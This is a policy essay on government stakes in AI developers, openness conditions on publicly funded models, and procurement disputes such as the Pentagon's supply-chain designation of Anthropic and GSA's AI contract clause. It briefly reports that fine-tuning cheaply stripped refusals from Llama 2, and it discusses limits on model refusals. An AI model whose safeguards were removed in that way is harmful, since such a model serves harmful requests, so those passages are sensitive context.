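Senator Bernie Sanders announced a much larger plan on 2 June. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The public would receive dividends, votes and board seats. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion.

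Neither plan depends on public money having paid for research. OpenAI's stake would be a gift or a negotiated deal, and the Sanders stake would be a tax. Neither would therefore require tracing funded inventions, and having no federal grants would not exempt a company. But a funding condition has the advantage that the recipient has agreed to it. A tax that takes half of a company's shares would almost certainly face a constitutional challenge.

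| | Intel, 2025 | OpenAI's reported offer | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Grants already promised | Voluntary contribution | Tax paid in shares |
| Size | About 10% of one company | 5%, ideally from every leading developer | 50% of the largest AI companies |
| Value at the time | $8.9 billion | $42.6 billion for OpenAI alone | $7 trillion, by the senator's estimate |
| Power | No board seats; votes mostly follow the board | Little, even if the shares carried votes | Half the votes and equal representation on boards |
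| Position in early December 2026 | Agreement in force | No deal announced | Not passed |

The money is less certain than these valuations suggest. Sanders's office said the fund could pay every American $1,000 a year, which would cost about $340 billion, or nearly 5% of the fund's value. Many AI companies pay no dividends and spend more than they earn. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The fund would have to sell shares to make the payments, and would lose votes by selling them. At the same payout rate, OpenAI's 5% would give each American about $6 a year.

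The two plans differ most in how much control they give the government. With half the votes and equal board representation, the government could block a decision by a developer's board, such as releasing a model the government considered dangerous, but it would need support from other directors to force a decision through. Sanders wants the power to block so that the public can stop decisions that hurt it. With a 5% stake, the government could do little more than ask questions at the annual meeting, though it would keep its powers as a regulator and customer.

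Those two roles conflict. Six days before the report about the 5% stake, OpenAI had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lutnick, one of the officials with whom Altman had discussed the stake, had reportedly warned him not to release the model without approval. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models. If the government had owned part of OpenAI but not of Anthropic, each of these decisions would have affected the value of its investment.

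Altman's plan to include every leading developer would make the government less tempted to favour one of them, but no less tempted to favour them as a group. American Action Forum's *AI*, from a centre-right think tank, argues that a government with directors on every board would manage the industry as a whole and weaken competition within it. To protect competition, American antitrust law generally bars anyone from being a director of two competing companies. The think tank also fears that companies would buy AI from whichever developer had the best connections in the White House.

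Critics on the left have a similar worry. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier accept Senator Sanders' goals but expect ownership to give companies more influence over government. They point out that Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies but has not made them greener. They would rather tax AI companies, for example on the energy their data centres use, and have public institutions build competing models, as Switzerland has done with Apertus.

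Norway's fund is a reasonable warning, but it holds small minority stakes and exists to earn money. The senator's bill would give the public half the votes and set an explicit purpose beyond profit. The main question is whether officials would use the votes for that purpose, which would somewhat reduce the dividends that made the fund popular.

Support for and opposition to a public stake in AI companies both cross party lines. President Trump said in June that he was considering a "partnership" with the AI companies, and Vice President JD Vance said the president preferred shares to cash payments. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that nationalising AI would speed up a merger of corporate and government power.

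Congress would have to create any fund, choose an agency to hold the shares and decide how to spend the income. It had done none of this by early December 2026, and no AI developer was known to have transferred shares to the government. If Senator Sanders's bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to start again with a new one. A developer could voluntarily agree to give the government a stake at any time, but this becomes harder to arrange once the developer has sold shares on the stock market, because outside shareholders can object to giving away part of their company.

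## What happens when the funder requires the model to be open?

A funder can require the recipient to give the result to everyone instead of asking for money or shares. The best evidence comes from the Human Genome Project, the international effort that sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. Its funders insisted on fast public release, while a private company sold some of the same information under restrictions, so economists could compare the two.

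### The 24-hour rule

In 1991 the Human Genome Project's American funders gave laboratories six months to release their data. That was too slow for many of the scientists, who met their funders in Bermuda in February 1996 and agreed that all human sequence from large publicly funded centres should go straight into the public domain. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data* reproduces the agreement. Officials from American, British, German, Japanese and European funders endorsed the agreement, partly to encourage research and partly to stop the centres from gaining "a privileged position in the exploitation and control" of the sequence.

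The agreement had no legal force until funders wrote it into their own policies. In April 1997 the US National Human Genome Research Institute told its large-scale grantees to publish any assembled stretch of 2,000 or more DNA letters within 24 hours (NHGRI, 2003). The other main funders had formal policies by early 1998, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018).

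The penalty for withholding data was mild. Heidi Williams (2012) notes in *Intellectual property rights and innovation* that a laboratory that did so could expect it to count against its next grant application. This was probably enough, because the laboratories needed repeated funding and anyone could check the public database to see whether they had deposited their data. A funder can check compliance with an openness rule far more easily than it can judge whether a price is reasonable.

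The rule put the scientists at a disadvantage, since a rival could analyse their data before they had published. In 2000 NHGRI extended the rule to raw data but let the producers reserve the first large-scale analysis. After a dispute about that exception, it proposed in 2003 to drop the restriction and rely on scientific etiquette. Openness has since been harder to maintain. UC Santa Cruz Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* argues that later studies, which have produced genetic data on tens of millions of people, have not kept to the Bermuda bargain.

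### What Celera's restrictions cost

Celera, a company led by the scientist Craig Venter, set out in 1998 to sequence the human genome within three years. It stopped in 2001 with an incomplete draft. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Between 2001 and 2003, Celera controlled 1,682 genes, about 6% of those now known, that the public project had not yet sequenced.

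Celera used contracts to control its data. Anyone could look at it, and academics could use it free for non-commercial research. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, even though everyone knew the data would be free within two years. Anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence.

Williams compared these genes with genes that the public project published in 2001. By 2009, the average Celera gene had 1.2 scientific publications, compared with 2.1 for the others. About 3% of Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

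That gap exaggerates the harm, because the public project had first sequenced genes with known medical importance and left Celera with less promising ones. Williams first controlled for how much scientists had published on each gene before anyone sequenced it, which reduced the estimated loss to between 20% and 30%. Then she followed each gene over time and found that research on it increased in the first year after it became public.

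Her third test used only Celera genes. The public project reached 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and their earlier publication records did not predict which came first. Once the restrictions ended, the later group attracted new papers at about the same rate as the earlier one. But the share of its genes that scientists had linked to a disease or other trait stayed lower, so the extra year of restrictions seems to have set this knowledge back by about a year, and researchers had not caught up by 2009.

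This is strong evidence that Celera's terms slowed later work, but as Williams says, it doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. The public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered, so the company may have caused all the genes to be sequenced sooner. She suggests that a government could have bought out Celera's rights and published the data, which would have rewarded the company without restricting users.

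Patents on genes seem to have done less harm than Celera's contracts. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared successful and unsuccessful patent applications on human genes and found no important effect on later research or investment. One plausible reason is that a patent application publishes the sequence, whereas Celera's users had to accept its terms before they could work with the data. Closed model weights are more like Celera's database than like a patented gene, but they are more restricted, because Celera let outsiders see its data.

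Two differences limit the comparison with AI. The genome was finite, so the public project could catch up with Celera and end its advantage, whereas a public AI project that is a year behind may stay a year behind. A gene sequence also remains correct, while a model loses much of its value when a better one appears. Each month of delay may therefore matter more for a model, but the benefit of each release does not last as long.

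### Four public programmes

Governments already pay for open models, although "open" can mean different things. Most developers of "open" models release only the weights and keep the training data and methods private, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. A fully open release also includes the data, the code and usually checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. People can use and adapt an open-weight model, but they need a fully open one to find out why it behaves as it does.

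The table compares four programmes.

| | Genesis-Science-1 (US) | Ai2's project (US) | Apertus (Switzerland) | Sovereign models (South Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public contribution | Research problems, data and testing by government scientists | $75 million, plus $77 million from Nvidia | Time on a state supercomputer and university staff | About 530 billion won ($380 million), mainly for chips and data |
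| Openness condition | A promise to release the weights | A fully open set of models is the purpose of the award | The universities chose full openness | Teams committed to open releases that allow commercial use |
| Licence | None announced | Apache 2.0 for Olmo 3 | Apache 2.0 | Varies by team |
| Release | Planned: weights, technical report, demonstrations | Weights, data, code, checkpoints and training logs | Weights, checkpoints, code and scripts for preparing the data | Mostly weights and technical reports |
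| Evidence of use | None yet | Research papers and some adoption by organisations | Swisscom offers it to business customers | Few independent figures |

Genesis-Science-1 is the newest of the four. The Energy Department announced it in July 2026 with Arcee AI, an American start-up that makes open-weight models, as part of the department's Genesis Mission. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a "trillion-parameter-class" model for long scientific tasks, such as repairing old code or working out why a simulation failed. Parameters are the individual numbers in the weights, so their count is a rough measure of a model's size. The release was due "later this year" but had not appeared by early December.

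Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026) describes an unusual division of work, in which the company will find the computing power and train the model, while government scientists supply material, set tasks and judge the results. The department is therefore contributing mostly in kind, with things that Arcee could not buy. This resembles the bargain described earlier, in which the laboratories' data would be worth more to a developer than a research award.

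The promised openness is limited. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1*, the release will consist of the weights, a technical report, and public examples of the working environments and demonstrations. It does not include the training data, some of which would be hard to publish anyway. Universities and companies can contribute material through a government website and propose their own terms of use (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). Contributors get early access to the model for testing, and the technical report will credit them.

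The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, has the clearest openness condition. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to pay it $75 million to build a "fully open suite" of models for American scientists, and Nvidia added $77 million. The project runs for five years, and Ai2 is to release the models with their weights and training data, according to Peddie's *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program*. A closed model would fail to meet the terms of the project. NSF used a cooperative agreement, which also brings in the ordinary federal rights over inventions and copyright, but those rights add little when the files are already public.

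Ai2 released Olmo 3, part of its best-known family of models, in November 2025. It comes in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, with permissive licences for the models, the data and the other training materials (InfoQ (2025)). The public award is only partly responsible for Olmo 3, because the computers it paid for did not start running until May 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) lists other results of the award, including Molmo 2, an image and video model whose 8-billion-parameter version beat its 72-billion-parameter predecessor on key tests.

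Most evidence of Olmo's use comes from Ai2 itself, but some of it is specific. Yuan He, then at Oxford, used Olmo to study how the number of times a name appears in the training data affects what a model knows about it, which nobody could do on a model with secret training data. Ai2's *How Olmo 3 earned the highest ethical rating from Nextcloud* reports that Nextcloud, whose office software the German federal government uses, chose Olmo 3 for organisations that want to run AI on their own machines. Neither example shows how many people benefit.

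Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages and released it in September 2025 in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They left out text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, even when the pages had been collected before the request. Because the public institutions developed the model themselves, no outside funder had to impose openness.

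South Korea's programme is the most ambitious. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by companies such as LG, SK Telecom and Naver, and planned to drop the weakest at regular reviews. The target was 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. At the first review, in January 2026, the ministry dropped Naver's team, which had used a component from a Chinese model although the rules required teams to build their own. The government thus enforced the national independence condition strictly, but it gave teams more freedom over licences. SK Telecom released a 519-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0, while LG wrote its own licence.

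### How far behind are they, and is it the money?

None of these programmes has released a frontier model. The strongest models of late 2026 are closed ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, and are some months behind.

The publicly backed models are further behind. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written by a member of the team, called the larger model the best of its size when it came out, but that size is modest. Ai2 has since also worked on much smaller models. Its *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, presents five, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. They are meant for researchers studying how models learn without much computing power, which is a good use of public money but a different aim from competing with Anthropic. Apertus was roughly level with Meta's open models of the previous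 year when it appeared. The Korean models came closest. LG reported in January 2026 that its entry ranked seventh among the world's open-weight models on one independent index.

Budget is the obvious explanation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operations cost as much as the five-year Ai2 award about every 19 hours, and as much as South Korea's budget about every two days. Much of Anthropic's spending goes to serving customers, but the difference is still very large.

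Large models have become less expensive to build, however. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that Arcee built Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, for about $20 million. NSF and Nvidia are together giving Ai2 about $30 million a year. A public funder with that budget could afford a model of that size every year, but not the rest of the development work. Ai2 estimates that exploratory experiments can take up 82% of the computing power in a training effort. In that case, a funder that paid only for the final run would cover less than a fifth of the computing bill, before salaries.

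Marin, a project that publishes its code, experiments and logs as it develops models, may help to separate the effect of computing power from other causes. In September 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion parameters on computing power donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the team publicly predicted the model's score on a standard test after the first stage of training, due to end on 1 December. If such predictions prove accurate, a public team could calculate in advance how much of a gap more computing power would close, at least at that stage.

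Money probably explains most of the gap, if it includes experiments, data and staff as well as the final training run. It cannot explain all of it, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders with fewer advanced chips. Public projects also move slowly. Ai2's computers came online about nine months after the award, by which time the leading developers had replaced their models. Fully open projects have to publish their training data, which limits what they can use, and Apertus gave up text that its competitors may have used.

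### Licences, and who can enforce them

A model's licence determines what "open" means for the people who use it. Public funders have paid for models under quite different licences.

The simplest open licence is a permissive one such as Apache 2.0. Anyone may use, change and sell the model, as long as they keep the copyright notices. The licence also covers the contributors' patents, and a user who sues over patents in the model loses that protection. The copyright owner, usually the developer, can enforce these terms, but they require very little of users. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a case about free software for model railways, a US federal appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open licence can be copyright infringement.

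Other licences allow free use but forbid particular purposes. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer in 2022, came with a list of banned uses, such as giving medical advice. Anyone who passed the model on had to pass on the bans. Meta's Llama licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. These terms are much harder to enforce because the developer has to find out what someone is doing on a private computer. The BLOOM group was also a research collaboration with no budget for lawsuits. Spammers and hostile governments can ignore the bans at almost no risk, so the bans mainly influence companies and hospitals that have lawyers and a reputation to protect.

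A developer can also let academics use the weights free and charge businesses, as the French developer Mistral did with its Large 2 model in 2024. The developer then has a financial reason to enforce the licence, and companies that sell products built on the model are fairly easy to find. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a public body funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, released its Falcon model with a 10% royalty on commercial revenue above $1 million, but it soon dropped the royalty and switched to Apache 2.0. Celera had much the same terms as Mistral, with free academic use and paid commercial use, and they held back later research and products, so this kind of licence may be a worse compromise for a funder than it looks.

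All of these licences have the weakness discussed earlier, that copyright may not protect weights at all. In that case the developer could rely only on contract, which binds people who accepted the terms, so someone who got the file from a third party might owe the developer nothing. This would matter little for a permissive licence, but a list of banned uses could become largely unenforceable.

The funder is normally not a party to the licence, so it cannot sue a user who breaks it, but it does have power over the developer. NSF could withhold later payments if Ai2 stopped publishing its data, just as the genome funders could mark down a laboratory. A funder that also wants to enforce the licence against users would have to hold the rights itself or share them with the developer. The Energy Department has not yet made this choice for Genesis-Science-1.

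### For and against release

Supporters of openness first point out that once people have copies of the weights, no company can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. This matters to a laboratory that needs to repeat an experiment years later. Arcee argues that some institutions "can't treat a model as a service", and the Energy Department makes the same point about preserving a particular version. For example, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market for several weeks in June 2026. Users with their own copies of an open model could have kept working.

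The argument for requiring open models is much stronger for research on AI itself, where the model is what the scientist wants to examine, than for science in general. Reflection AI, another American developer of open models, went further when it agreed to supply the national laboratories, saying "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model," according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). That is clearly too strong, and it comes from a company with open models to offer. The same laboratories have closed models from other Genesis partners, and scientists have long made discoveries with instruments whose makers kept the design secret.

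Ai2 argues that if most of the computing power goes on experiments, publishing them saves others from repeating the work. The genome evidence gives this some support, because research rose when restrictions ended. But the benefits of reuse are uneven, because a university can study a small model on a few chips but needs expensive hardware to run one with a trillion parameters. Cloud companies and well-funded start-ups would be among the first to profit from a large public release, with no duty to share what they earn. A funder that also wants money back would have to collect it through taxes.

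The main objection is that nobody can undo a release. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can update the model for every user the same day. With an open model, the developer can publish a corrected version, but the old one stays in circulation. Users can also remove a model's safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on computing to make Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model stop refusing harmful requests.

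A developer can respond by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from the training data of small models. The filtering caused no obvious loss of other abilities, and the models resisted extensive further training meant to restore the knowledge. But a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt. It is also unclear how well filtering would work for general skills such as hacking, which overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

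Another reply is that the risk of releasing a model depends on what people can already get. Releasing Olmo 3 gave criminals nothing important, since stronger Chinese models were free to download. The same reasoning weakens the worry that foreign rivals gain from a model American taxpayers supported. A Chinese company has little to learn from an open model weaker than its own, and American companies also build on Chinese models. Arcee says part of its aim is to give American institutions an alternative to models made under another country's laws.

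Both replies justify openness for every publicly backed model released so far, but they weaken as public models improve and would fail for one that was clearly ahead of anything else available. Releasing such a model would give its new abilities to every government and criminal group with enough hardware, and the funder could not undo the release. So requiring all publicly funded models to be open is sensible at today's budgets but would be reckless as a permanent commitment. A funder could instead require release only after safety tests, or only once other open models have caught up. Researchers would then wait longer for access, and the Celera study suggests that even a year's wait does lasting harm.

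### Publicly run models instead

Some people, including Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, would rather the state built or ran its own models than attached conditions to private ones. The basic argument is that conditions reach only developers who want the money, and the leading ones hardly need it. A public body that runs its own model can decide what data goes in, who gets access and how long a version stays available, without enforcing conditions against a reluctant company. A public model could also hold down prices for everyone, since private developers would have to compete with it.

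Governments have started by running models, which is much cheaper than developing them. In May 2026 Argonne National Laboratory opened a service that lets researchers across the United States use language models on its computers. TechIntelPro's *Argonne Launches AI Inference Service for Open Science* (2026) lists open-weight models from Google, Meta and OpenAI among those available, along with the laboratory's own AuroraGPT. Such a service gives the public much of the benefit of private development, and the companies cannot withdraw the models they have already released. But it depends on those companies to keep releasing new ones.

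At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's operating expenses would reach $70 billion a year, about two-thirds of what all US federal agencies committed to basic and applied research in 2023. A public developer of frontier models could spend less if it had fewer customers, but it would have to keep spending because a leading model would be ordinary a year later. It would also have to compete for engineers with companies that pay far more than governments do.

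A cheaper public model would still be useful. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines, or a statistics office that needs the same results next year, may prefer a stable model that is a year behind to a better one that could change at any time. For around $20 million to $150 million, a government can serve users like these fairly well. It would gain almost no influence over frontier developers, except perhaps over their prices for the simpler tasks that its model can also handle.

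## Who decides how the state may use a model it pays for?

A government can gain some control over a frontier model by negotiating terms when it buys access, even if it funded none of the research. The seller of a closed model still decides what the model will do after the sale, so the contract has to settle whose rules apply when an agency wants to use it in a way the developer forbids. The sharpest disputes over government use of AI have been about terms like these, not patents or grants.

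### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon paid for its 2025 agreement with Anthropic out of its research budget, but they disagreed, as a customer and supplier might, over how a finished model could be used. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work. Its contracts still barred the use of its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Under that term, only the law would limit what the military did with a model.

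Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk, and Anthropic received notice by email the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government also told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as the law firm Burr & Forman notes in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*.

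Supply-chain-risk laws let the government keep products out of its systems if someone might use them for sabotage or spying. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two of these laws, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts.

The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was itself a security risk. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a commentary that sides with the Pentagon, Eastman (2026) says the military need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Another argument is that Congress, the courts and elected officials decide what the armed forces may do, so a company that sells them tools should not add rules of its own.

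Anthropic warned that companies would now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. It also argued that the Secretary had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

The Pentagon's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude but a weaker reason for a designation, because the Pentagon could have let the contract end and bought another model. The designation also keeps contractors from using Claude in the department's systems, and its effect may extend beyond those systems. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that, after the appeal ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely.

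The two sides also disagreed over whether the law alone sets enough limits. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons. The requirement that people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force comes from a Pentagon directive, which the department can change. Agencies can also buy some commercial data about Americans without a warrant. "Any lawful use" therefore permits more than it seems to, and officials can widen it without a vote in Congress. The Pentagon could fairly reply that Anthropic's terms were also imprecise. "Mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning, so the company would have had a large say in what it covered.

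### Two courts

In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one of the designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covers. The government's case was easier because the law refers to the risk that any person, not only a foreign enemy, might sabotage or manipulate a system.

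On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the ruling conflicts with the California decision (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the rehearing. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, since full-court rehearings are rare.

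The government-wide ban evidently did not last. On 27 October the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, expanded its agreement with Anthropic. Agencies get a 40% discount on Claude usage with no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. One department thus treats the company as a security risk while the government offers its models to others at a discount. These positions are compatible if the danger lies in military operations, but they suggest that the government objected to Anthropic's terms for military use more than to any general fault in Claude.

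### The March clause

On 6 March, the day the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal, GSA proposed similar terms in a draft clause for its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts from which agencies buy commercial products. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required every seller of AI under these contracts to grant the government an irrevocable, royalty-free licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose". Agencies would still pay the contract price. The licence would last only as long as the contract, so "irrevocable" meant that the seller could not end it early.

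The draft also said the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the seller's own policies, but it stated that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. Refusals come partly from filters and instructions placed around a model and partly from its training, which shapes the weights. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) observes that the rule would have limited the filters and other safeguards that operate while the model runs. A developer that wanted to keep its limits would therefore have had a reason to build them into the weights, which the clause did not require it to change.

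Under the draft, agencies would have owned every "custom development", including any model that a seller fine-tuned specifically for the government, while the seller kept its base model. Ownership did not guarantee that an agency would have a copy of its custom model. The draft required the seller to let agencies export their data and documents but did not mention the weights. The seller also had to delete custom models when the contract ended unless the government told it otherwise, so an agency that forgot to ask for a copy could have lost its model.

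The clause took precedence over any conflicting commercial terms from the seller. It would have overridden a developer's list of banned uses even if the government bought the model through a reseller, because the reseller was responsible for the developer's compliance. The parties to a particular order could avoid this only by agreeing to change the licence and ownership terms.

The draft also covered changes developers make to a model after the sale. Before replacing a model with a major new version, sellers had to make a reasonable effort to let agencies test the two side by side for 30 days. They had to report any change that materially weakened safety or accuracy within seven days. No research funding rule offers comparable protection.

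### What GSA withdrew, and the position now

Contractors objected strongly, and GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. It dropped both the broad licence and the ban on refusals, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's comparison of the two drafts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Under the revised draft, an agency could use a model only for the purposes and scope of work in its contract, and only through the commercially available features it needed. Sellers did not have to disclose source code, weights or trade secrets (Crowell & Moring (2026), *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*).

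The government still owned its data and any custom developments. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence but asked GSA to narrow the ownership terms as well (PSC (2026)). The June draft was stricter in two respects. It required sellers to "ensure" that their models followed the administration's "unbiased AI principles", where the March draft had asked only for commercial efforts. It also removed the freedom to renegotiate terms order by order, so any change needed the contracting officer's written authorisation.

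At the end of September GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that officials could use the clause at once and that it took effect on 19 October. GSA planned to add it to the Schedule contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A formal rule, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

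Will does not mention the broad licence returning in the account of the changes. The clause still overrides conflicting commercial terms, but that matters less without a right to any lawful use, because a developer's ban on a purpose outside the contract no longer conflicts with it. The government can now suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas in June it could do so only until the seller had fixed a performance problem.

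Under the final text, contractors also need not pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to the suppliers of fully open models, but this exemption does not cover open-weight models. Contractors could therefore be more willing to build on a model like Olmo than on one whose developer releases only the weights.

### Buyers' rights and funders' rights

The table sets GSA's two drafts beside the government use licence under the Bayh-Dole Act.

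| | Government use licence | GSA's March draft | GSA's June draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The federal government, and anyone working on its behalf | Any body that may buy through GSA, and its authorised contractors | The government, under its contract |
| How long it lasts | Until the patent expires | Until the contract ends | Until the contract ends |
| What the government may use | One invention | The whole working AI system | The commercial features needed for the contract |
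| For what purposes | Any government purpose | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes stated in the contract |
| What the government owns | Normally nothing | Its data and any custom developments | Its data and any custom developments |
| Direct gain to the public | None | None | None |

A funder's licence lasts much longer than a buyer's but covers much less. A government that paid for a training method could use it long after the company had lost interest, but it would still need a model. A buyer gets a working model immediately and loses it when the contract ends, unless the developer agrees to renew. The purchase contract is far more useful to a military planner who wants a particular model next month, while the funder's licence is more useful to a government that intends to train its own models.

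GSA's ownership rule also reverses the Bayh-Dole bargain, which leaves title with the recipient. If a disability benefits agency had hired a seller to fine-tune a model to read medical records, the March draft would have required the seller to keep the custom model confidential and reserve it for the government. A hospital that wanted the same tool could have got it only with a contracting officer's written permission. The rule protects sensitive information, but it would also have kept useful work from the taxpayers who paid for it.

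Neither kind of right lets a member of the public use a model or pay less for one. The public benefits only indirectly, if agencies provide better services or spend less. March-in and openness conditions at least aim to make the result available to people outside government.

### Does more government control mean more accountability?

Supporters of strong government rights can make a democratic argument for them. Voters can remove an administration, Congress can change the law and courts can review what officials do. The managers who write a developer's usage policy are unelected and can rewrite it whenever they like. A private company that can decide which lawful military operations its software will support therefore holds a kind of public power without being accountable to the public.

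The objection is that "the government" in these contracts means the officials in office at the time. Every administration that took office during a broad licence's term would inherit it, whatever the public thought of its original purposes. Governments also tend to classify the uses that Anthropic excluded, so voters and judges would be among the last to find out about them. The California court found that officials had used a procurement power to punish a supplier for its speech, and the threat to Harvard's patents raised a similar worry about research funding rights.

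GSA's "unbiased AI" terms illustrate the objection. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI" principles. The March draft of GSA's terms named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of a dogma that models must not favour. A government with different politics could have named a different example without changing anything else in the clause.

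The September text dropped most of this language. It calls for "reasonable efforts" by sellers towards accuracy and objectivity, but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant and worried that officials could use it to refuse to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought an administration could still try to coerce a seller, though the shorter clause left less room for "political weaponization" (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). Both are predicting how officials will behave, because the clause is too new to have a record of use.

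The clause makes sellers more accountable to agencies. The March draft gave officials a summary of the steps behind a model's output, records of who had seen government data, and the right to run their own tests. But it did not require agencies to publish how they used a model or what their tests found, and it kept sellers' confidential documents from the public unless the law required disclosure. Civilian agencies list many of their AI uses each year under a separate policy, but the Pentagon is exempt.

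The democratic argument is therefore convincing for rights to inspect and test a model, provided the results reach someone outside the agency. It is a much weaker argument for a right to override a developer's limits, because the contract adds no check on the officials who would use that right, and existing checks are weakest where the work is secret.

A developer's veto is also an unreliable safeguard. Anthropic's exclusions restrained the Pentagon only while it used Claude, and by September the department was preparing to move its classified AI work to other suppliers. A company can also drop its rules when it needs the business. A law against either use would bind every supplier and later administration until Congress repealed it.

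## What would a clause for frontier models have to say, and would developers sign it?

A workable clause would need a price, a quantity and a trigger that outsiders can check, and it would have to cover each new model automatically. Leading developers would probably accept a clause that gave public researchers cheap access, because it would cost them little. They would have much less reason to accept one that could make them hand over their model weights. The US Energy Department has drafted part of such a clause in the sample agreements it published in 2026 for its Genesis Mission.

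### The Genesis agreements

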